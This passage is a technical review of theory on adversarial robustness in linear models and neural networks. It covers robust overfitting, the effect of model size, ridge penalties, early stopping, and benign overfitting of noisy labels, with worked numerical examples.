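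Without an attack, the model shows double descent, with a peak at N = n, and the lowest test error occurs with infinitely many features. Attacks change this. Hassani and Javanmard report the following for three training points per dimension:

- With noise-free targets and a radius of up to 0.5, the robust risk is lowest at a finite number of features above n, and then rises as N grows.
- With noise of variance 0.5, the same happens for radii of up to 0.05.
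- With a radius of 1 or more, the robust risk first rises with N, peaks somewhere above N = n and then falls, but it never falls below the risk of predicting zero.

With more data per dimension, the model with the lowest robust risk can be smaller. At a radius of 0.1, with ten or more training points per dimension, Hassani and Javanmard find a case in which the robust risk is lowest when the model has fewer features than training points. In another case, with 100 or 1,000 points per dimension, adding features always raises the robust risk.

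These results appear to conflict with theorems by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which show that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Under their conditions, the steepest slope of a model that interpolates (fits every training point) is at least of order √(nd/N), so a small model that interpolates must change its output sharply between points. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model may not need to interpolate. A small model that misses some training points can have gentle slopes everywhere.

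Larger neural networks have given mixed results. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had lower robust error on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues found that larger ResNets did better than smaller ones when trained with Muon, but not when trained with stochastic gradient descent. Hassani and Javanmard cite a 2021 study in which greater width improved standard accuracy but often made predictions less stable under perturbation.

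In the random features model, extra parameters can reduce robustness, but this does not imply that they will do so in a trained network. The random features model's first layer cannot learn features that are stable under attack, while a wider trained network may use its extra capacity to do so. The model's targets are also linear, so a moderate number of features is enough to represent them, whereas recognising photographs may require many more. The theory describes the model that minimises the adversarial loss without a ridge penalty, while Rice and colleagues used weight decay and reported results for both early and late checkpoints.

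### Exact results for classification

Similar exact results exist for linear classifiers. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derive the standard and robust test errors in the proportional regime, for attacks in a range of norms and two ways of generating the labels. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, divide the inputs into blocks of features that differ in how useful they are for prediction and how easily an attacker can exploit them. They find that adversarial training can protect some directions without reducing accuracy, so the tradeoff depends on the structure of the data as well as the radius. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the effect of a further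 penalty on the weights and find that the choice of norm matters more as attacks become stronger, particularly when data are scarce.

### Gradient descent with a changing penalty

All these results describe the fully trained model. Sabelli instead calculates the risk during stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial least-squares loss. The inputs are again Gaussian and the attack is again ℓ2, but the input variance can differ between directions. Each step uses one new data point, and the number of steps grows in proportion to d.

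On average, each step moves the weights as a step of ridge regression would. The penalty is the λ in the formula for the best tradeoff with m = 0, except that A now describes the current weights:

λ = (ε² + √(2/π) εA) / (1 + √(2/π) ε/A)

The step size is also multiplied by 1 + √(2/π) ε/A. This factor appears in the denominator of λ because the attack increases the gradient term that fits the data as well as the term that shrinks the weights towards zero.

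In the earlier example with equal variances, unit noise and ε = 0.5, if training starts from 0.1 times the true weights, the residuals are large compared with the weights, so the penalty is 5.5 and the step size is 1.03 times the nominal one. As the weights grow towards 0.52 times the true ones, the penalty falls to 0.93 and the step size rises to 1.19 times the nominal one.

The match with ridge regression is only approximate, because the random part of each step differs slightly. Sabelli proves that over a fixed period of training, the two risk curves differ by at most a constant times ε²(1/2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.18ε². In simulations, the curves almost coincide.

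If A settles at a fixed value, so does the penalty λ, and the weights approach the ridge regression solution for that λ. Sabelli's evidence that A settles is numerical. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the final weight is s/(s + λ) times the true weight. With λ = 1, the model keeps 91% of the true weight in a direction of variance 10, half in a direction of variance 1 and 9% in a direction of variance 0.1.

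### Thresholds without noise

For noise-free targets and very small steps, the final weights depend on where the radius ε falls relative to two thresholds. When all variances are 1, the thresholds are √(2/π), or about 0.80, and √(π/2), or about 1.25. If ε is at most 0.80, the penalty falls to zero during training and the model recovers the true weights. Between the thresholds, the model shrinks the weights. At ε = 1, for example, the final penalty is 1 and the weights are half the true ones. If ε is 1.25 or more, the weights go to zero.

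When the targets are noise-free, the residuals are zero at the true weights, so A and the penalty are zero there too. Any noise makes A positive at that point, which removes the lower threshold, so even a small attack shrinks the weights a little.

Unequal variances lower the first threshold. For two directions with variances 1 and 0.1 and equal true weights, it falls from 0.80 to 0.34, while the second threshold falls only from 1.25 to 1.20. A weight in the low-variance direction contributes little to accurate predictions but lets an ℓ2 attacker change the prediction as much as any other weight of the same size does, so adversarial training shrinks it more.

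### Step size and fresh data

Sabelli also finds that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant step guarantees this because every residual is zero at the solution. In adversarial training, individual data points still change the weights at the optimum, so a constant step leaves them fluctuating near it. The largest step guaranteed to bring the weights closer to the optimum shrinks to zero as they approach it.

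Lowering the step size reduces these fluctuations, which could explain why robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell sharply just after the first drop in the learning rate. The error then rose, but Sabelli's model cannot explain this because it draws a fresh sample at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit.

Rice and colleagues' main run trained the network on the same 50,000 images 200 times. The corresponding experiment in Sabelli's model would use 10 million different images once each. In the example with limited data, the training residuals shrank and weakened the penalty. That cannot happen in Sabelli's model, because it has not yet trained on each new image, so the image's residual is also a test residual. To produce robust overfitting, a linear model has to fit the same training points repeatedly, or fit a fixed sample with a weaker and weaker penalty.

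## Interpolation that hurts robustness without any noise

Donhauser and colleagues fit linear models to a fixed sample with progressively weaker ridge penalties and find that the robust risk eventually rises, even when every training label is correct. They present this as the first theoretical result on robust overfitting. The usual argument against interpolation, that it fits errors in the labels, does not apply here. Earlier work on standard risk had also suggested that models with many more dimensions than training points need no penalty.

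The analysis covers regression under ℓ2 attacks and classification under ℓ∞ attacks. In both, the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates and the test attacks are consistent. The true weights w* therefore have zero robust risk, and any remaining error comes from having too little data.

### Two parts of the error in regression

In the regression problem, w* has length 1. The fitted weights have a component along w*, which should equal 1, and a remainder w⊥ orthogonal to w*, which should equal 0. Let A be the squared error of the first part and B the squared length of the second. The standard risk is S = A + B. A consistent attack cannot move an input along w*, so it changes the prediction only through w⊥, and the robust risk is

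R = S + 2√(2/π) ε√(BS) + ε²B

This is Javanmard and colleagues' formula for ordinary attacks, with the length of w⊥ in place of the length of w. Both parts count equally in the standard risk, but if B is zero the attack has no effect, however large A is.

When d exceeds n, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of w* onto the space that the training inputs span. A random n-dimensional space captures a fraction n/d = 1/γ of the squared length of w*. The projection therefore has squared length 1/γ, and its component along w* is also 1/γ, which gives

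A = (1 − 1/γ)² and B = 1/γ − 1/γ²

With two dimensions per training point (γ = 2), A and B are both 0.25 and the standard risk is 0.50. An attack of radius 0.4 adds 0.23 through the middle term of R and 0.04 through the last, so the robust risk is about 0.766.

For ridge regression, Donhauser and colleagues derive the limits of A and B from random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. Without noise, the component along w* falls short of 1 by

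p = (γ − 1 − λ + √((γ − 1 − λ)² + 4γλ)) / (2γ)

Then A = p² and S = p − λp′, where p′ is the rate at which p grows with λ. For γ = 2 and λ = 0.3, p = (0.7 + 1.7)/4 = 0.6 and p′ ≈ 0.235, so A = 0.36, S ≈ 0.53 and B ≈ 0.17.

The table compares three penalties at γ = 2 and ε = 0.4. The robust training error is the mean squared error when the same kind of attack perturbs the training inputs.

| Model | Component along w* | Length of w⊥ | Standard risk | Robust training error | Robust risk |
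|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.780 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.748 |
| Interpolator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.766 |

As λ falls from 0.3 to zero, the robust risk rises while the standard risk and the robust training error both fall. The same three changes occurred late in training on CIFAR-10, though the robust risk rises by only about 2% in the linear model.

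For every attack radius, some positive penalty lowers the robust risk. The standard risk is lowest at λ = 0, where its curve is flat, so a very small penalty hardly changes it. But the same penalty lowers B and raises A, both at a rate of 2/γ² per unit of λ. The attack can exploit only B, so the penalty makes the model more robust.

### How much of the gain is shrinkage

A ridge penalty shortens the weight vector and also changes its direction, but its whole gain in robustness comes from the shortening. At γ = 2, multiplying all the interpolator's weights by 0.75 lowers its robust risk from 0.766 to 0.728, which is lower than any ridge penalty achieves (the best is 0.746, at λ ≈ 0.2). The ridge penalty makes the direction slightly worse, increasing the angle between the fitted and true weights from 45 degrees for the interpolator to about 46 degrees at λ = 0.3.

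At γ = 8, the interpolator's component along w* is only 0.125, and w⊥ has length 0.33. Its robust risk is about 1.09, which is worse than the 1.00 of a model that predicts zero for every input. The best ridge penalty, λ of about 55, shrinks the weights almost to nothing and achieves 0.999, so with this little data, a model under this attack can hardly do better than always predicting zero.

The harm also depends on which interpolator training finds. The true weights are an interpolator with zero robust risk, since they fit all the noise-free training points exactly. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty instead finds their projection onto the span of the training points, because the projection has a smaller norm. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) extends the analysis to smooth functions that need not be linear, and proves lower bounds on robust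 risk that hold for every interpolator, whatever algorithm produces it. Models that fit their training data very closely have a much larger robust risk than the best possible, while models that fit less closely can match the best possible rate.

### Regression models trained without attacks

Donhauser and colleagues train their regression models without attacks and introduce them only at test time. They avoid training with consistent attacks because the loss would reach zero only when every residual and w⊥ are zero, so training would recover w* exactly. They also avoid training with ordinary ℓ2 attacks, which they argue prevents interpolation and acts much like a ridge penalty.

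The second reason holds only for large enough radii. Ribeiro and colleagues later proved that adversarial training below a certain radius returns the minimum-norm interpolator, so a model trained with a very weak attack would also have the interpolator's robust risk of 0.766 at γ = 2.

Even so, the regression theorem describes a different situation from the CIFAR-10 experiments. In those experiments, robust overfitting is the loss, late in training, of robustness that adversarial training had produced, whereas a network trained without attacks has almost no robustness to lose.

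The gain from shrinkage doesn't carry over to classification either. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 0.75 changes none of its predictions, with or without an attack, so a penalty can reduce the error rate only by improving the direction of the weights.

### Where adversarial training of a classifier ends

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent approaches. They assume that some linear boundary separates all the perturbed training points and use the exponential loss, which for a point with label y is

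exp(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖*))

The quantity inside the inner brackets is the point's score after the worst attack. If it is positive for every point, doubling the weights doubles every score and lowers every loss, so the weights grow without limit. As they grow, the points with the smallest scores account for almost all of the remaining loss. Gradient descent therefore turns the weights towards the robust max-margin classifier, which is the direction that makes the smallest attacked score as large as possible for weights of a given Euclidean length.

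For a single training point x = (2, 1) with a positive label, the best direction for the weight vector w without an attack is (2, 1). An ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), so the best direction becomes (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε up to 1. At ε = 0.5 this is (1.5, 0.5), and at ε = 1 it is (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. An ℓ2 attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, which depends only on the length of w, so the best direction remains (2, 1).

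Li and colleagues prove that ℓ2 adversarial training reaches the same maximum-margin classifier as ordinary training, but much faster. After T steps, the error of ordinary training can still be of order 1/log T, while that of adversarial training with a radius suited to T is about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million steps, these errors are about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

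If the radius is too large for any boundary to separate the perturbed points, the weights settle at a finite length. Adversarial training then gives the same solution as ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. A stronger attack can therefore prevent interpolation and regularise the classifier.

### Simulations with eight dimensions per training point

Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 points in 8,000 dimensions with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.1. Only the first coordinate determines the label, so the true weight vector is w* = (1, 0, …, 0). They minimised the adversarial logistic loss plus a ridge penalty with weight λ, which they gradually reduced.

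The classifier reached 100% robust training accuracy while λ was still fairly large. Reducing λ well beyond that point substantially increased the robust test error. Standard test error also increased, as it did in Rice and colleagues' ImageNet runs but not on CIFAR-10. Gradient descent without a penalty showed the same pattern over 500,000 steps, and stopping it early gave lower standard and robust errors than the robust max-margin classifier.

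These runs used ordinary attacks, which pushed about 8% of the training points across the true boundary. Training with consistent attacks avoids these wrong labels, but the overfitting remained. Both kinds of training gave similar robust errors at radius 0.1, and in both a positive penalty improved on the robust max-margin classifier. Robust overfitting in this model therefore does not require memorising labels that the attack has made wrong.

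For classification too, Donhauser and colleagues prove exact limits for the standard and robust errors, using the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. The errors depend on three properties of the fitted weights: the component along w*, the Euclidean length of w⊥ and the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In their theorem, the attack radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, since otherwise an ℓ∞ attack on weights spread over all coordinates would flip every prediction. As the radius shrinks, the share of labels that an ordinary attack can make wrong also falls to zero. The limit is therefore the same for both kinds of attack, and the evidence that 8% wrong labels make little difference comes from the simulations.

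A penalty gave almost no benefit in training with ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attack has the same effect on all weight vectors of equal length, so adversarial training is unlikely to find a different direction from ordinary training. This linear model does not reproduce the rise in robust error seen under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

### The sparsity explanation

To explain why a weaker penalty can make an ℓ∞-trained classifier less robust, Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it spreads the weights over more coordinates. A consistent ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights outside the first coordinate. For a given Euclidean length, this sum is larger when the weights are spread more widely.

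Suppose the fitted weights have length 1 and point 30 degrees away from w*, so that w⊥ has length 0.5. The standard error is 30/180, or about 17%, however w⊥ is spread across the coordinates. If w⊥ is spread equally over k coordinates, an attack of radius 0.1 lowers the score by 0.05√k.

| Irrelevant coordinates with weight | Reduction in score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 17% | 28% |
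| 100 | 0.5 | 17% | 42% |
| 400 | 1.0 | 17% | 69% |
| 7,999 | 4.5 | 17% | almost 100% |

A strong ridge penalty keeps the weights small, and for small weights the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Training then maximises the average attacked score instead of the smallest one. It does this by multiplying each coordinate by the label and averaging the products over the training set. For consistent attacks, it then moves the averages of all coordinates except the first towards zero by ε, and sets any that were within ε of zero to zero. The weights are proportional to the resulting averages.

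In the simulated problem, the first coordinate's average is about 0.80. The averages of the irrelevant coordinates differ from zero only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A threshold of 0.1 is more than three standard deviations from zero, so only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant coordinates keep any weight. A strong penalty therefore nearly recovers the true weights.

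With a vanishing penalty, training maximises the smallest attacked score. Some training points lie close to the true boundary; the closest of 1,000 is typically 0.001 away. The classifier can place its own boundary further from these points only by giving weight to irrelevant coordinates. In 8,000 dimensions, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so a change in the weights that raises one point's score does little for the others. The classifier therefore has to spread its weight over many coordinates to raise all the low scores.

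The true weights give a high average score but a very low minimum score, so maximising the minimum leads away from them. In simulations, Donhauser and colleagues found that the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm closely followed the robust error as λ changed. The average attacked score also fell as the minimum rose. These simulations support the conjecture, but no theorem shows that the robust max-margin classifier is denser than the penalised one.

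The explanation also relies on the true weights being sparse. Donhauser and colleagues chose sparse true weights to suit ℓ∞ training, which favours sparse solutions. In regression under ℓ2 attacks, by contrast, the risks are the same for sparse and dense true weights of equal ℓ2 norm.

### Wrong labels that lower the robust error

If the robust max-margin classifier itself is the problem, preventing training from reaching it might help. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of some training points and training with consistent attacks and no penalty. With few flips, a boundary could still separate all the perturbed points, and training still ended at the robust max-margin classifier. Once there were enough flips that no such boundary existed, the training loss stayed above zero, and the robust error fell below that of the classifier trained on correct labels.

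Strong ordinary attacks had a similar effect. In experiments with 500 dimensions and 200 or 1,000 training points, training with ordinary and consistent attacks gave similar robust errors at small radii, but ordinary attacks gave lower error at large radii. With 1,000 points, strong ordinary attacks kept the training loss above zero, but consistent attacks did not. This could help because, by Li and colleagues' result, adversarial training then acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

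Neither effect makes wrong labels desirable. At every level of label flipping, the best ridge penalty gave a lower robust error than no penalty, and Donhauser and colleagues advise against adding wrong labels on purpose. Label noise that a model fits exactly can itself be harmful. The experiment shows that robust error can fall because training can no longer fit its data, even when the data have become worse.

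### How much damage consistent attacks can do

Vilucchio and colleagues measure how much the orthogonal weights matter for classifiers. For noise-free labels and an ℓ2 attack, a consistent attack of radius ε causes exactly the same error as an ordinary attack of radius

ε‖w⊥‖₂ / ‖w‖₂

For weights 30 degrees from w*, this ratio is 0.5, so a consistent attack needs twice the radius to flip as many predictions. With independent standard normal coordinates, an ℓ2 attack of radius 1 can flip 38% of this classifier's predictions if it is consistent and 68% if it is unrestricted. In 8,000 dimensions, a change of length 1 is only about 1% of the length of an input.

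For other attacks, a distance measured in the dual norm replaces the length of w⊥. If the true weights lie on a single coordinate and the attack is ℓ∞, this distance is the sum of the absolute values of the irrelevant weights, as in the sparsity explanation. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the weights in the attack's dual norm. This analysis supports the claim that sparse weights resist ℓ∞ attacks, but not the claim that a stronger ridge penalty makes the weights sparser.

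More data reduces the error under both kinds of attack. When data are very scarce, the fitted weights are almost entirely orthogonal to w*, so consistent and ordinary attacks cause nearly the same error. As the sample grows, the error under consistent attacks falls faster, because w⊥ shrinks relative to w. Under Vilucchio and colleagues' assumptions about the true weights, no estimator can eliminate w⊥ with a finite number of data points per dimension, so even the best possible training method leaves some vulnerability to consistent attacks.

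They also distinguish two ways of counting errors under consistent attacks. The consistent robust error includes points that the model misclassified before the attack, whereas the consistent boundary error counts only correct predictions that the attack overturns. To study the effect of model size, they use data in which a few hidden variables determine the label and the model sees a larger number of noisy features. Over the range of sizes they plot, adding features slightly raises the boundary error but lowers the consistent robust error, because the larger models make fewer mistakes before the attack.

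This pattern also appeared with a two-layer neural network in place of the linear classifier. In the linear model, both trends reverse when the number of features is extremely large. A study that measures only one of the two errors, or only one range of model sizes, could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether larger models are more robust. The main comparisons of model size use a training radius and ridge penalty tuned for the lowest error, so they describe well-regularised classifiers and do not test how much a vanishing penalty would hurt.

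### Penalties and early stopping

The results of Donhauser and colleagues are stronger for the penalty λ than for early stopping:

- **Regression with a penalty.** They prove an exact formula for the robust risk at every λ. The formula implies that some positive penalty improves on the interpolator for every attack radius when d exceeds n.
- **Regression with early stopping.** They infer the benefit from the known similarity between ridge regression and gradient descent, without a separate theorem for the robust risk.
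- **Classification with a penalty.** They prove exact limits, but the limits are the solutions of equations that are hard to interpret. The advantage of λ = 1 over a vanishing penalty appears when they solve these equations numerically at a radius of 0.05, and simulations with 1,000 points agree.
- **Classification with early stopping.** They have no proof, only the simulation with eight dimensions per training point.

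They also tested early stopping on small neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 3. To remove images that might be mislabelled or ambiguous, they first discarded every image that any of three test networks took more than 100 epochs to fit. Early-stopped networks were still more robust than fully trained ones, by at most about 5 percentage points. This filtering makes label noise an unlikely cause, though some of the remaining images may still be ambiguous.

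A theorem on early stopping does exist for a related regression problem. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss with unlimited data and then attack the resulting model. When all input directions have equal variance, gradient descent from zero follows a straight line towards the true weights. After time t (the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size), the weights are

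w = (1 − e⁻ᵗ) w*

Suppose the features have equal variance, the true weights w* have length 1, and there is no noise. Under an ordinary ℓ2 attack of radius 1, the robust risk is lowest at half the true weights, which gradient descent reaches at t ≈ 0.69. The robust risk there is about 0.90, compared with 1.00 at the end of training. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that stopping at the best time gives the lowest possible robust risk when the variances are equal, and at most 1.69 times the lowest possible when they differ.

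The guarantee depends on the attack. If the attacker can move inputs much further in some directions than in others, every point on the path can be far from optimal. Scetbon and Dohmatob correct this by rescaling the features to match the attack before running gradient descent.

Early stopping helps in their equal-variance example for a different reason than in the noise-free problems of Donhauser and colleagues. Every point on the straight path has w⊥ = 0, so a consistent attack would have no effect, and training to the end would give zero robust risk. With unlimited data, early stopping protects only against attacks that change the true target. It helps against consistent attacks when the training set is too small to determine the direction of w*, but the evidence for this still comes mainly from the similarity with ridge regression and from simulations.

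## Fitting noisy labels: when it is harmless and when it damages robustness

Donhauser and colleagues showed that models can overfit without any noise, but real training sets also contain wrong labels, which large models often fit exactly. Researchers call this benign overfitting when the standard test error stays close to the best possible. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether overfitting can also be benign under attack. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit wrong labels and still have nearly the lowest possible standard and robust errors. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the standard risk of minimum-norm regression can tend to zero while its robust risk grows without limit.

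| | Chen and colleagues | Hao and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classification, measured by error rate | Regression, measured by squared error |
| Inputs | Two clusters, with similar noise in every coordinate | A few high-variance directions and a long tail of low-variance ones |
| Dimension | At least of order n² | Many more tail directions than training points |
| Noise | A small share of wrong labels | Noise variance far above the total tail variance divided by n |
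| Training | Gradient descent with ℓp attacks | Minimum-norm or ridge regression without attacks |
| Attack at test time | The same ℓp attack, with a bounded radius | An ℓ2 attack of any fixed radius |

### How fitting noise lengthens the weights

Suppose there are 100 training points, and the target equals the first input coordinate, which has variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. The inputs also have 10,000 tail coordinates, each with variance 0.0001, that do not affect the target.

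The tail parts of the training points are nearly orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The minimum-norm interpolator gives the first coordinate a weight of about 0.99 and uses the tail to fit the residuals, which are almost entirely noise. Adding r times a training point's tail part to the weights raises the prediction at that point by about r, barely changes the predictions at the others, and adds about r² to the squared length of the weight vector. The noise has a mean square of 1, so fitting all 100 points adds about 100. The fitted weight vector therefore has a length of about 10, whereas the true one has length 1.

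In general, if the tail variances sum to T and the noise has variance σ², fitting the noise adds about nσ²/T to the squared length of the weights. Hao and Zhang prove a lower bound of this form.

These long weights do little harm on ordinary new inputs, whose tail parts are unrelated to those of the training points. In the example, they add 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the standard risk. But an attacker can move the input directly along the weight vector, which changes the prediction by ε‖w‖₂. At radius 0.1, the change is 1, as large as the typical noise.

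The next table shows both risks as the number of training points n grows, with n² tail coordinates whose variances still sum to 1. The risks are measured against the noise-free target, as in the theorem, and the attack has radius 0.1.

| Training points | Length of the weights | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0002 | 100 |

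More data improves the model's predictions but also makes it more vulnerable, because each new point adds more noise to fit. Without noise, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator never exceeds that of the true weights, so the robust risk stays bounded.

### A rise in robust error alone

The example with 100 points also shows how robust error can rise late in training while standard error hardly changes. Here a shrinking ridge penalty stands in for training time, the attack has radius 0.03, and the errors include the noise in the targets.

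| Penalty λ | Length of the weights | Robust training error | Robust test error | Standard test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.09 | 1.60 | 1.02 |

Robust test error rises by about half. Adversarial training at this radius would typically end at the same interpolator, since the interpolation threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues is about 0.036 here. Ordinary training also ends there, with a standard test error of 1.02. Benign overfitting can therefore explain why standard test error does not rise comparably in ordinary training, which the earlier linear examples explained less well.

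Adversarial training at a larger radius limits the damage. The adversarial training loss equals the mean squared target when all weights are zero, so ε‖w‖₂ at the minimum cannot exceed the root mean square of the targets. Robust risk can therefore grow without limit only if training uses no attacks or its attacks become much weaker than the test attacks.

### Ridge regression as a remedy

In the example, a ridge penalty of 0.09 lowers the robust risk at radius 0.1 from 1.3 to 0.06 and slightly lowers the standard risk. The penalty helps because it shrinks the tail weights much more than the weight on the useful coordinate, which has a far higher variance than the tail.

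Hao and Zhang prove that ridge regression faces a tradeoff when both the variances and the true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next (in one of their examples, direction i has variance 1/i). A penalty strong enough to shorten the weights then also removes part of the true signal. For every penalty strength λ, either the robust risk grows without limit or the standard risk exceeds the interpolator's by an ever-growing factor. The theorem compares speeds of convergence, so it does not rule out a penalty that keeps the model robust while its standard risk tends to zero more slowly than the interpolator's.

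If the variances or true weights fall quickly, keeping only the leading directions gives both accuracy and robustness. But Hao and Zhang point out that choosing how many to keep requires knowledge of the covariance that is rarely available. They also extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values.

### Why a classifier can tolerate wrong labels

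Chen and colleagues study two classes centred at μ and −μ. Suppose μ has length 20, the noise has variance 1 in each of 100,000 dimensions, and five of the 50 training points have wrong labels. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks ends at the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. We can calculate this classifier by treating the noise in different points as exactly orthogonal.

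The classifier's weight vector is a sum of the training points, each multiplied by its label and a positive coefficient. The coefficients of the five mislabelled points are only about 1.3 times those of the others. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the losses on any two points stay within a constant factor of each other during training, so the mislabelled points never dominate the sum.

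All the training points end up about 47 units from the boundary, on the side that matches their labels, so the classifier can still fit the wrong labels under an attack of radius 1. New points from the two clusters lie on the correct side at an average distance of 6.3, with a standard deviation of 1. The average distance would be 8.2 if all the training labels were correct. The attack reduces the average distance from 6.3 to 5.3, which still leaves fewer than one error in ten million. If 10% of the test labels are also wrong, the robust error is about 10%, the lowest possible.

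The result depends on well-separated classes. With centres of length 5, the average distance falls to 0.44, and the classifier misclassifies 33% of new points without an attack and 71% under an attack of radius 1. Most of the 33% error comes from the weak signal, since it would be 29% even with correct training labels. The average distance grows roughly in proportion to ‖μ‖₂²/√d, so Chen and colleagues need the length of the centres to grow faster than d^(1/4).

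Attacks that can change every coordinate are more damaging. In the example with centres of length 20, changing each coordinate by 0.025 is enough to cancel the average distance of 6.3. For comparison, each coordinate of μ is 0.063 if μ is spread evenly. For p above 2, the theorem therefore requires a tighter limit on the radius as the dimension grows.

### What accounts for the opposite conclusions

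Most of the difference comes from the total variance T available for fitting noise. In the regression example, T is 1 and there are n = 100 points, so fitting the noise requires a weight vector with a large norm. A much larger T would allow a smaller norm, but minimum-norm regression gives the useful coordinate a weight of n/(n + T), which would then shrink towards zero and ruin the predictions.

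A classifier avoids this problem because only the direction of its weights affects its predictions. In the classification example, T is about 100,000, so short weights can fit every label. The useful part of the weights is also small, but its contribution to the score only has to exceed the noise.

Hao and Zhang consider the two theorems consistent, because benign overfitting in the classifier requires a low noise level. Their own theorem requires a noise variance far above T/n. In the classification example, T/n is 2,000, and ordinary label noise would be far below that.

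Adversarial training itself explains little of the difference, at least for ℓ2 attacks, since ordinary training leads to the same classifier.

### Tests on simulated data and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 simulated points, 10% of them mislabelled, in up to 2,500 dimensions. Every classifier fitted its training labels exactly. When the length of μ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, standard and robust error fell steadily towards 10%. When it grew only as d^0.2, both errors fell at first and then rose. Small neural networks behaved similarly.

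CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, since n² is 2.5 billion and each image has only 3,072 values. In the version published in 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether the data's distribution matters. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to CIFAR-10, kept only the images that were likely under it, and adversarially trained an 18-layer ResNet on them for 100 epochs. Robust overfitting essentially disappeared when they used only the aeroplane and car classes, and became much weaker when they used all ten.

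This agrees with the theorem but does not show that the Gaussian shape was responsible. The filter also removes unusual images, which are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

### Label noise created by the attack

The regression example needs noisy targets, but CIFAR-10 has fairly clean labels. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training itself creates label noise. Each image has a true label distribution, the probability of each label given that image. An attack that makes a cat look slightly more like a dog might shift this distribution from 100% cat to 90% cat and 10% dog, but the training label stays "cat". They count the difference as 10% label noise.

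They prove a lower bound on this noise for attacks on a classifier that knows the true label distribution. Leaving out a term that vanishes in large samples, the bound is

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels before the attack. L limits how steeply the probability of the assigned label can change, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the training images. At small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. If q = 1, the bound does not guarantee any label noise.

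Noise in this sense is milder than randomly flipped labels. If every image in a group is 90% likely to be a cat and all are labelled "cat", no two labels conflict. A network can then fit them without memorising individual images, and its only error will be overconfidence.

Researchers also disagree about whether the true distribution shifts at all. Raghunathan and colleagues stress that people still classify imperceptibly altered images correctly. Dong and colleagues approximate the true distribution with the predictions of trained networks, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate for individual images.

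### Overfitting on a fixed augmented set

Dong and colleagues tested their explanation using what was effectively plain data augmentation. They perturbed each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an attack on an adversarially trained network, and then trained a Wide ResNet on these fixed images in the standard way. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation radius was 16/255. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise, even when the noise had a radius of 80/255.

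Worst-case copies can therefore cause overfitting even when they stay fixed during training, while random copies did not cause it here. This supports the label-noise explanation. But unlike Gaussian noise, attacks also add patterns that a network associates with other classes, and a network could learn from these patterns whether or not they change the true label distribution.

In adversarial training, overfitting also disappeared at small radii and weakened when the training set contained only images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. Both results fit the bound. But Wei and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that overfitting weakened at radii above 8/255, where stronger attacks should distort the labels more. The bound also does not explain why the choice of optimiser matters as much as Yan and colleagues found.

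### A second fall in robust error

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Researchers had seen this in ordinary training, often only after adding many wrong labels. If attacks create label noise, longer adversarial training should show the same pattern without added noise.

Dong and colleagues found this pattern in a Wide ResNet, whose robust test error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. They conclude that robust overfitting is the early part of a longer curve.

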